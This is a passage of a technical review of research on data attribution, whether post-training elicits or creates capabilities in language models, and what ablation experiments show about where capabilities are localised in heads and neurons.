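Influence estimates for language models have had mixed results so far. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting examples or giving them more weight. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a better result for planted falsehoods, such as training texts with "Italy" changed to "Canada". Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity reduced the false answers more than retraining without examples picked by simpler baselines.

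Repetition is one reason it is hard to trace what a model knows to particular training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, an attribution method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Ranking documents by the words they shared with the question worked well throughout.

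Yu and colleagues traced the failures partly to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the derivatives of the usual loss contain a factor of 1 − *p*. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth of what it would without that factor, even if it states the fact. Removing the factor improved results on a separate benchmark that does involve retraining, by up to 4.9 times.

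But a better ranking doesn't establish which documents were needed. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them will probably change very little, though removing all 50 would stop the model from learning it. No single document was needed, and several might have been enough, so a method can correctly find the documents that teach a fact without finding one the model needed.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to a mechanism, the induction head. They measured each training sample's influence on how well a head works as an induction head, rather than on the error on a question, and counted only that head's weights. They then retrained Pythia models of up to 160 million weights over the period in which induction heads form. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating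 those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX code and meaningless strings.

Chen, Luo and Pan take these results to show that the samples were both necessary and sufficient. However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the samples were deleted or repeated, and the scores still rose when only 5% of the samples in the period contributed to training. This is consistent with the samples making learning faster. Chen, Luo and Pan also conclude that whether the heads eventually form depends on the data in general, not on a few special samples.

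They also found that in-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, and they present this as causal evidence of a link. They measured in-context learning by how much better the model predicts a token late in a text than tokens near the beginning. Şahin and colleagues found that a very similar measure mostly reflects copying. Their altered model did badly on it, but matched the ordinary model on tokens that copying couldn't predict. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Repetitive text makes induction heads form sooner, and copying improves with them, but a model can learn from examples like the one about capital cities without much of either.

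## Whether later training adds a capability or brings out one already there

If a model fails at a task after pretraining and succeeds after post-training, then post-training made the difference. It may have built the capability, or it may have made an existing one easier to see. Which of these happened depends on the *base model*, the model as it was before the later training. The base model could have been in any of three states:

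- It does the task reliably, at least with a suitable prompt.
- It does the task rarely, say once in a hundred attempts, whatever the prompt.
- It never does the task, but a small change to its weights would make it do so.

A model that does a task reliably with some prompt already has the capability, and later training only saves users the trouble of finding the prompt. It's harder to say whether a model already has the capability if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, or would succeed after a small change to its weights.

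### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers measure rare success with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a success rate of 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, and the ranking of two models can change with *k*. Suppose a base model solves every problem 1% of the time, and post-training turns it into a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest:

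| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1% | 63% |
| After post-training | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who asks each question once will much prefer the trained model. But it has lost half of the problems altogether.

With a high *k*, a model can also score well by guessing, as in the earlier example of 500 guesses among 100 possible answers. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has a pass@1000 of about 63%, the same as the base model's pass@100 in the table. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the correct attempts to estimate how many were right by accident. Even when the reasoning is sound, somebody has to find the one good attempt among a thousand, which requires something the model lacks.

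### The case for reweighting

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, which is a reason to expect it to make existing behaviour more frequent and add little new behaviour.

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). According to Qu's summary, their models did much better at pass@1 after reinforcement learning, but the base models often caught up when given enough attempts. The table above shows how this can happen.

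Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive what such training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means we rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and gets a reward of 1, the only wrong answer starts at 99% and gets a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The multiplier for the right answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its new probability is 99.6%. A rare answer now appears nearly every time, so a big jump in a benchmark score doesn't by itself show that the model has a new capability. If the right answer had started at one in a billion, it would have reached only about 0.002%.

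With a weaker penalty, β = 0.02, the multiplier is about 5 × 10²¹, enough to lift even the one-in-a-billion answer to near certainty. But the formula describes an ideal result, and real training has to find the answer by sampling. An answer that occurs once in a billion attempts will probably never come up and so never be rewarded.

Experiments with random rewards give more direct evidence. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts with rewards drawn at random. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose, replicating an earlier result. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the mathematics must have come from the existing weights. Their explanation is that the model samples its most common answers most often, so these collect the most reward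 by chance; for this model, those answers were often right. The same kind of training cut the accuracy of another language model, OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

### Rewards for partial progress

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model has a negligible probability of producing, provided that the rewards are *dense*, meaning that they give credit for partial success. One of their tasks was to produce a particular film quotation word for word. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B did so in 0.48% of 10,000 samples. Training with a *sparse* reward, given only for the complete quotation, raised this to 10.0%. Training instead with a dense reward, based on how many characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the quotation, raised it to 48.8%.

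Their other task was a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training with a sparse reward raised this to 10.2%. For the dense reward, a larger model judged whether each attempt had completed five steps towards the solution, and success rose to 92.2%.

The improvement is large, but these results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, because both behaviours already occurred, though rarely, before the training. A success rate of 0.48% gives a pass@1000 of about 99%, and the base model solved the AIME problem five times in 128 attempts. Where the base model's measured rate was 0.00%, as for Qwen3-8B on the quotation, it stayed at 0.00% after training with the dense reward. The experiment shows that partial credit makes it much easier to turn rare success into frequent success.

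Dense rewards also supply information. Clay and colleagues had to know the quotation to calculate the distance from it, and they wrote the five steps for one problem whose answer they knew. If such a reward did teach a model something it had never produced, much of what the model learned would have come from the reward.

In one failed run, they trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer to the AIME problem, then applied reinforcement learning with dense rewards. The problem asks for the number of whole-number points, within a limited range, on two lines that cross at the origin. The lines have 67 and 51 such points, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. After reinforcement learning, the copy still never answered 117, but its average reward had risen to about 0.6. A response scores 0.6 if it completes all five steps without the right final answer, or if it answers 118, which counts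 the origin twice. The copy seems to have learned nearly everything that earned a reward except the last step.

### Problems the base model didn't solve

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) gives better evidence for new capabilities. It describes a model, built on GLM 4.5 Air, that was trained by reinforcement learning to search large document collections. On a benchmark that asks for reports on biomedical questions, the researchers compared the best score among *k* attempts before and after training. The best score improved at every *k* they tried, and the trained model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of sixteen. If training had only made the model choose its good answers more consistently, the best of many attempts should hardly have improved. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, because it is hard to write a good biomedical report by chance.

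The researchers also followed individual questions from a different search task. Of the questions that the base model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. It had not trained on these questions, because the researchers had excluded from training every question that the base model always or never solved.

They call this direct evidence that training expanded the model's capabilities. That is too strong for the 37.2%, because "never solved" means only that the base model failed 16 times. A question that the base model solves on 5% of attempts has a 44% chance of producing 16 failures in a row, and a 56% chance of being solved at least once in a fresh set of 16, without any further training. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many of the questions the base model solves in a second set of 16 attempts. The comparison of best scores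 doesn't have this problem, but it stops at 16 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' work caught up only at large *k*.

### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu think part of this dispute is about words, and they propose definitions to settle it. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Post-training is *elicitation* if it changes the probabilities of behaviours within this set, and *creation* if it brings new behaviours into the set.

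On these definitions, the training method doesn't determine whether later training adds a capability or brings out one already there. Demonstrations written by a stronger model can contain solutions that the student would never have found, and reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for leaving the base model may only reweight solutions the model could already produce. The common description of fine-tuning on demonstrations as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery can therefore be misleading. A comparison of the two methods has to specify where the demonstrations came from.

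Li and Liu also identify behaviour behind a "barrier", which requires a long series of unlikely steps before any success can be rewarded. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove something similar for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Where the base model does no better than chance, training that rewards only complete answers may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If each correct token is rewarded, the number can grow in proportion to the length. Similarly, a lock with twelve ten-position dials has a trillion combinations, but if each dial clicks when it is right, 120 tries are enough. So when a task needs a long series of steps that the base model can't already take together, partial credit can make learning practical, not just faster.

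The weakness of these definitions is that the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the sampling budget. Suppose a base model does something once in 10,000 attempts. Training that makes this behaviour common counts as elicitation for a laboratory that can draw a million samples, but as creation for a student who can draw only a hundred, even though the weights and the training are the same. Li and Liu accept this, and they ask anyone who claims a new capability to specify the mechanism behind the gain. Their definitions are useful for planning post-training, since the budget determines what reinforcement learning can find. They are less useful for saying what the base model's weights realised, because that doesn't depend on the budget.

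### Having the parts without the whole

A base model may be able to do every step of a task without ever combining the steps into a complete solution. Qu therefore measures two things before post-training. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces complete solutions across as many sampled attempts as is feasible. *Primitive coverage* is its success rate on its weakest component skill, with each skill tested alone. If both are high, reinforcement learning should amplify the ability the model already has. If the model has the skills but produces no complete solutions, it has to learn to combine them, and if it lacks a skill, it has to learn that too.

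To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. *Rotate* moves the first digit to the end, and *increment* adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different selections of examples, gave all of them the same reinforcement learning, and measured pass@1 before and after on 150 new problems:

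| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotate only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

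The models that had learned both operations separately could do each almost perfectly, yet none solved any mixed problem in 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then improved Gemma but not the two Qwen models. According to its training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which was apparently enough to get learning started. A score of zero on one set of problems is therefore poor evidence that a model never succeeds.

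After 100 mixed sequences, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 as well, from 18% to 48%. The model could now solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, so the training did more than make it consistent. Qu also cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on separate functions could learn unseen combinations of them through reinforcement learning. If a capability is defined as something a model would reliably succeed at if it tried, a model that can rotate and increment but never does both in sequence lacks the capability to do both. Reinforcement learning can add that capability by combining abilities the model already has.

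The measure of component skills is less convincing. Models trained on *increment* only inside mixed sequences scored close to zero when Qu tested that operation alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, so the isolated test missed a skill that depended on its context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. The measure is also harder to apply to natural tasks, because a proof or a program can usually be broken into steps in several ways.

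### Random changes to the weights

All these methods look for a capability in what the base model produces. One can also look at other models close to it in weight space. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did this by adding random noise to the weights, with no training at all. For language models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, they made 1,000 noisy copies of each and tested every copy. The noise on each weight came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005. They then measured the *solution density*:

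density(m) = share of noisy copies that score at least m points above the original

The density of neighbours that were better at a given task rose steadily with the size of the model. Small models had mostly worse neighbours, while large models had many better ones. Hardly any neighbour was better at every task, though. In tests of 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, a copy that improved on one task often got worse at another.

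Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They make thousands of noisy copies, keep the 50 that do best on some training problems, and answer each new problem by a vote among those 50. With 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the method took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors and reached 70% accuracy on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. It failed on a model of 0.1 billion weights, and models without pretraining scored near zero at every size.

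A much smaller experiment suggests that variety in the pretraining data helps produce the useful neighbours. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested copies of it, with noise added to their weights, on continuing a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise had hardly any effect. After training on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them nearly right. A network trained only on straight lines was already so good that noise couldn't improve it.

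The gains on GSM8K came partly from formatting. The method brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 percentage points were problems the original model had solved but written in a format the checking program rejected, and another 12.3 points were problems it had answered wrongly. The voting, which also helps other methods, may account for some of those 12.3 points.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the random search on 18 language models. They made 300 noisy copies of each model, kept the 20 that did best on one set of GSM8K problems, and tested those 20 on other problems. The second set of problems guards against luck, since the best of 300 copies on any one test will have been somewhat lucky. In 12 of the 18 models, the search found "experts", copies whose improvement held up on the new problems. On average, only a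 fifth of the selected copies were experts.

The search was less successful on nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher, finding experts in only 8 of the 18 models. So a large pretrained model may well have useful neighbours, but the number varies a lot with the model and the task.

### What nearness shows

If a small random change often makes a model better at mathematics, one could conclude that the model already had the capability, that it was ready to acquire it, or neither.

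The small exclusive-or network from earlier shows that a network can lack a capability even when a small change to its weights would add it. Its output was h₁ − 2h₂. If we change the −2 to −1.4, the input (1, 1) gives 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which counts as 1 when the cut-off is 0.5. The network now computes "or", and no prompt would make it compute exclusive-or. But the weight only has to fall below −1.5 for the network to get all four inputs right. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to that one weight is enough 31% of the time.

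If the weight had been 0, the network would still have computed "or", but the same noise would have produced exclusive-or only about three times in 100 trillion. Although neither network can compute exclusive-or, the noise is far more likely to give the original network that ability. This difference is in the networks' weights and can't be detected from their current answers, which are identical.

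Nearness does show that most of what the task requires was already there, for the same reason as with the silenced attention heads in SmolLM3. Choosing 50 of 5,000 random copies supplies at most about 400 bits, far too little to teach school mathematics. But the exclusive-or network needed less than two bits and still lacked the capability until it received them. A small amount of added information is therefore evidence that the parts were present, but it doesn't settle whether the model could already use them.

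The density of good neighbours also depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In the network with the weight −1.4, we can rescale the second neuron by 10, as before, without changing any output. But the outgoing weight is then −0.14 and has to fall below −0.15, so the same noise on it succeeds 48% of the time instead of 31%. Differences between large and small models at a single noise level may therefore partly reflect differences in the scale of their weights. Gröger and colleagues reduced this problem by trying several noise levels.

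Nearness thus shows different things depending on what the change did. The original model clearly had the capability when it gave GSM8K answers in the wrong format, since it had solved those problems. A model that could do the steps but not combine them is better described as "ready to acquire" the capability. A change that makes a model favour the most common answer on a benchmark may raise its score even if the model neither had the capability nor was ready to acquire it. The same choice between descriptions arises when brief retraining restores a capability that someone tried to remove.

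### Inside the model before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only brings out what is there, the model's internal computation should stay mostly the same. Gröger and colleagues compared activations in 18 models before and after adapting them to 17 tasks and nine other behaviours. They used *LoRA*, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. For every input, they split the change in a layer's activations into two parts:

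change for this input = average change over all inputs + remainder

Fine-tuning mostly pushed the activations in the same direction for every input. The measure of this splits each change into the average across inputs and a remainder. If fine-tuning changes an activation by 5, 6 and 4 on three inputs, the average change is 5 and the remainders are 0, 1 and −1. The average's share of the mean squared change is then 25/25.7, or 97%. Across the 17 tasks, the measured share was 83%. It was 81% for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

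Gröger and colleagues then trained that push on its own. Their *shift adapter* adds one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, whatever the input. It averaged 74.6% accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. Yet it trained far fewer numbers than LoRA, about 40,000 against 9.2 million on one model with 1.5 billion weights. Borrowing Aristotle's terms, they say the base model has the expertise as *potentiality*, a capacity not in use, and the push makes it *actual*.

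A good argument for this reading is that the push is the same for every question, so the original weights have to compute any difference between the answers to two questions. But a fixed push can also carry new information. Two of the nine behaviours followed arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a table of word pairs, that no model could have known from pretraining. A shift adapter learned both as well as LoRA did.

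Gröger and colleagues reply that a push makes a capacity actual only if it also works on inputs that weren't in the training data. This rules out memorised tables, but too much may still count as already present. Take a network that outputs its input plus *b*, where *b* is 0. Changing *b* to 3 makes the network add 3 to every number, including numbers it never trained on. It already had a way of adding a constant, but it's odd to say it could already add 3.

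Comparing pretraining checkpoints gives the potentiality view its best support, because the shift adapter mostly fails at an early one. Gröger and colleagues tried to get OLMo-2-7B to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the model wrote in at least 40 of them with LoRA but only 7 or 8 with the shift adapter. After 105 billion tokens, it wrote in 38 to 41 with the shift adapter. LoRA apparently had to teach the early checkpoint something that the model later learned from further pretraining.

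The average part of LoRA's effect doesn't fully explain how the fine-tuned models work, because the rest of the effect can also produce most of the improvement alone. On the 17 tasks, keeping only the average part preserved 85% of the improvement. Removing it and keeping the rest preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing it preserved 75% and 84%. Activations that move in the same direction could also feed different computations later in the model, so these measurements don't establish that the same heads and neurons produce the answers before and after fine-tuning.

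The researchers behind *KARL* compared functions within the task instead of activations. Their search agent has two jobs, to look for documents and to summarise its notes when they get too long. Either the base model or a version trained by reinforcement learning could do each job, and the score on the search benchmark depended mainly on who wrote the summaries:

| Model that searches | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
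|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the searcher added 0.02, while replacing only the summariser added 0.10. Most of the improvement in search therefore came from better notes, and the base model's searching was already nearly as good as the trained model's. Someone who looked only at the final scores might have concluded that training had taught the model to search, or had brought out a hidden ability to do so.

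## What ablation shows about where a capability is

*Ablation* changes parts of a single model, rather than swapping whole models as *KARL* did. An experimenter switches off or replaces one part and checks what the network can no longer do. If it loses one capability and keeps the others, people often say that the lost capability is *localised* in that part. But "localised" has several meanings, and ablation gives direct evidence about only one of them.

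### Readable, causal and editable

A capability can be localised in a small part of a network in any of these senses:

- *Readable*: someone who observes only that part can recover the information that the capability involves.
- *Causal*: intervening on that part changes how well the network does the task, without wrecking everything else.
- *Editable*: changing the weights of that part alone can change the capability in a chosen way, with little effect on others.

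Network A, one of the two small exclusive-or networks from earlier, shows how the first two can differ. Its neurons are h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The answer is readable from h₁ alone, because h₁ is the number of ones in the input and the right answer is 1 exactly when h₁ is 1. But the network's answers depend causally on both neurons. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, and the output is 0 only because the network subtracts 2h₂.

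A claim that a capability is localised also needs a unit and a limit. The unit is the kind of part the experimenter counts, such as heads, neurons or layers, and the limit is how many of them the location may include. Without a limit the claim is trivial, since every capability is localised in the network as a whole. The limit is only meaningful once the unit is specified, because one layer of a language model can contain dozens of heads and thousands of neurons.

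### What to put in place of the missing part

Later layers need some input from the part that an experimenter switches off, so something has to replace its output. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* uses zeros.
- *Mean ablation* uses the part's average output over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the part's output on another input, picked at random.

The exclusive-or networks show what difference this makes. In network B, h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. If we zero h₂ in each network, the outputs are:

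| Input | Right answer | A without h₂ | B without h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A now fails only on (1, 1), and B fails only on (0, 1). Both score 75%, so the scores alone don't show that h₂ has a different role in each network.

Mean ablation sets h₂ to 0.25 in both networks. If we again count an output of 0.5 or more as 1, each network fails on the same input as before. With resampling, the borrowed value of h₂ is 0 three times out of four, and A fails on (1, 1). Otherwise it is 1, and A gets (1, 1) right but fails on (0, 1) and (1, 0). An experimenter would conclude that h₂ matters for one input after zeroing it, but for three after resampling it.

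Each replacement has a drawback. A part of a large network may never output zeros in normal use, so some of the damage from zeroing it may come from giving later layers an input unlike any in training. An average output has a more typical size, but it may not occur in normal use either. A resampled output occurs in normal use, but it carries information about a different input, and the results vary from draw to draw.

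If a network fails when an experimenter ablates a part, the part is *necessary* for the task, at least in this network and with this replacement. To test whether it is *sufficient*, the experimenter has to keep the part and ablate the rest. In network A, h₂ is necessary for getting all four inputs right but not sufficient, because with h₁ at zero the output is never positive and the network always answers 0.

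### Switching off random sets of heads

The most systematic search for the heads behind particular capabilities is by Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They studied six language models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B, the one they examined most closely, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so testing every head separately would take 1,024 evaluations. They used 100:

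1. Pick about 20 heads at random and set their outputs to zero.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.
3. Repeat with other sets, so that each head is off about equally often.
4. Estimate the effect of each head from all the scores together.

The last step assumes that the effects add up:

score with a set of heads off ≈ baseline + sum of the effects of those heads

A hundred scores can't determine 1,024 unknown effects, so Bair and colleagues also assume that only a few heads matter. They estimate the effects with lasso regression, which fits them to the scores but adds a penalty proportional to their total size. The penalty pushes most of the estimates to exactly zero. If accuracy collapses in two runs and only one head was off in both, the regression tends to attribute the loss to that head instead of spreading it across forty heads.

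They then switched off the five heads with the worst estimated effects and tested the model on the full benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points. "General" is the average of four tests of language understanding and knowledge, and the second arithmetic test consists of short calculations.

| Heads switched off in Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five found by the regression, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
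| The same search, heads set to their mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, set to zero | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

This loss is large and selective, and the model originally solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems. It doesn't depend on replacing the heads' outputs with zeros. It also isn't tied to one dataset, since switching off heads found with the arithmetic test lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Two of the heads account for most of the loss, about 35 points together. In the other five models, switching off five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 22.8 and 60.5 points.

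The additivity assumption is easy to test in the exclusive-or networks. In B, zeroing either neuron lowers accuracy by 25 points and zeroing both lowers it by 50, so the effects add up. In A, zeroing h₁ lowers accuracy by 50 points and zeroing h₂ lowers it by 25, but zeroing both lowers it by 50, not 75. Bair and colleagues treat such interactions as noise and justify this by the damage that ablating the selected heads does. That is good evidence for the heads the method finds, but it doesn't show whether the method misses others.

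With only 100 runs, the method misses some heads. If each head is switched off in two of the runs, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that some other head was off in exactly the same two, which makes them impossible to distinguish by score. On average, 100 runs found one of the top two heads identified by a search that tested every head separately.

The results for other capabilities were more mixed. Ablating five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.7 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, by 18.3 points on finding rhymes, and by 80.0 points on swearing. The swearing score was the number of swear words in the model's answers to 12 requests for them. A model that had only become more reluctant to swear would also score low, so the drop may reflect a change in propensity rather than the loss of a capability.

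Bair and colleagues say that a task's heads are necessary but not sufficient for performing it. In preliminary tests, they kept those heads and switched off most of the others, and the model did badly. This was to be expected, because answering an arithmetic question, for example, also requires processing its text.

The search also found heads that nearly every task depends on, which Bair and colleagues call *universal heads* and excluded from the results above. Most are in the first two layers. Switching off a single one in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general tests. The model often repeated one sentence on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. Without the general tests, this head would have looked like the most important mathematics head in the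 model.

### Skills that share neurons

Bair and colleagues asked whether removing a few parts destroys a skill. Michaud and colleagues tested whether the parts that one skill needs are separate from those that other skills need. They used a version of their parity task in which one network learned two families of subtasks. Each family had three simple parities of three bits each, and a composite task that combined them into a parity of nine bits.

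They then tried to keep the first composite task and remove the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the first task, then pruned the network starting with the neurons that changed it least. Performance dropped quickly. But after 1,000 further training steps on the first task alone, the network recovered even when they had pruned many more neurons. That is too little training to learn a nine-bit parity from scratch, so much of the mechanism must have survived the pruning.

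When Michaud and colleagues pruned as hard as they could while still being able to restore the first task, a little training often restored some of the second task too. They had selected neurons only for their usefulness to the first task, so some of these neurons must have served both. The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks pruning for the first task permanently removed the second. Whether pruning can separate two skills can therefore differ between networks with the same architecture and training data.

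Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found something similar in an even simpler case, where they trained networks on two functions that had no inputs or outputs in common. Networks with one hidden layer kept the functions separate. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the connections between one function's inputs and the other's outputs were not reliably weaker than the useful connections. Pruning during training removed them. So ordinary training may mix even unrelated functions.

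Michaud and colleagues found no sign that their pruning method could pick out a language model's neurons for a particular skill. They pruned the MLP neurons of Llama-3.2-1B that seemed least relevant to Python code, and compared this with pruning neurons at random. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, models pruned either way did equally well.

These results are compatible with the selective damage from five heads, because two skills can each depend on a few parts of their own and share everything else. Removing one skill's own parts then damages only that skill, but extracting the skill requires taking the shared parts too. The experiments also used different units, and attention heads may specialise more than neurons do. Bair and colleagues measured the damage immediately, whereas Michaud and colleagues retrained first. A short period of training might restore the arithmetic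 of a model without its five heads.

### Capabilities and single facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that capabilities can be localised but individual facts can't. To test the claim about facts, they had a language model reword each of 1,000 facts four times, then applied three existing methods for locating facts to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. A method that finds where a fact is stored should point to the same place for every wording. The locations found for different wordings overlapped by 37.3% at best, though the paper attributes this figure to different methods in its introduction and results.

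In a further test, one of the methods did no better than choosing neurons at random. Zeroing the neurons it chose lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of the facts, while zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. This counts heavily against the method, but it doesn't show that facts have no location, since a better method might find one.

To locate capabilities, Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's estimated contribution over many examples and kept the neurons whose averages stood out. In Llama2-7B, the neurons selected using each half of a set of 1,600 GSM8K problems overlapped by 96.42%. The selected neurons made up 0.14% of the model's MLP neurons.

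However, the comparison with facts is unfair. An average over 800 problems is much steadier than a score from a single prompt, so neurons with slightly higher averages would turn up in both halves whether or not they did most of the computation. A fairer test would average over hundreds of wordings of one fact.

Huang and colleagues' ablations don't show selective damage either. Llama2-7B solved none of the GSM8K problems before ablation, so removing neurons couldn't lower its score. Removing the "GSM8K neurons" lowered accuracy by 16 points on recognising emotions and by 37 points on judging film reviews. Removing the neurons they had located for the emotion test lowered accuracy on the same two tasks slightly less, by 14 and 36 points.

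They also fine-tuned the model on GSM8K. When they trained only the located neurons, it scored 24.5% after one pass through the data. When they set those neurons to zero and trained all the others, it scored 25.4%. The located neurons are evidently a good place to train, because the model scored 0% after one pass when they trained the same number of random neurons instead. But the rest of the network could learn the task without the located neurons. The head experiments better support the view that capabilities have locations. It is still unclear whether facts differ from capabilities in this respect.

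### Networks that repair themselves

All these experiments measure importance by the damage ablation does, which can mislead if the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of how much a layer helps a 7-billion-weight model complete factual statements. One is the layer's *direct effect*, or how much its own contribution to the residual stream raises the score of the model's preferred next token. The other is how far that score drops when the layer is ablated.

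Ablating a layer should lower the model's score for its predicted token by at least the layer's direct effect on that score, because later layers lose an input as well. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more than usual, partly making up for the loss. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The model was trained without *dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training, so it had not been trained to compensate for missing parts.

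Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In these experiments, the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the score was higher without the head.

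Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from other parts of the model taking over. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Without the head the score would be 14.5, but if everything else grows by 2%, it is 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect is strongest with zero ablation. In one small model, zero-ablating a helpful head could even raise the right token's score.

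Because of self-repair, ablating a part can do little damage even if the intact network uses it. Large damage still shows that the network depends on the part. The search with random sets of heads has the same problem. Each run on Llama-3.1-8B switched off about 2% of the heads, so two heads that could fully replace each other would both be off only about once in 2,500 runs. With 100 runs, the regression would probably estimate an effect of zero for both.

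### What selective damage can mean

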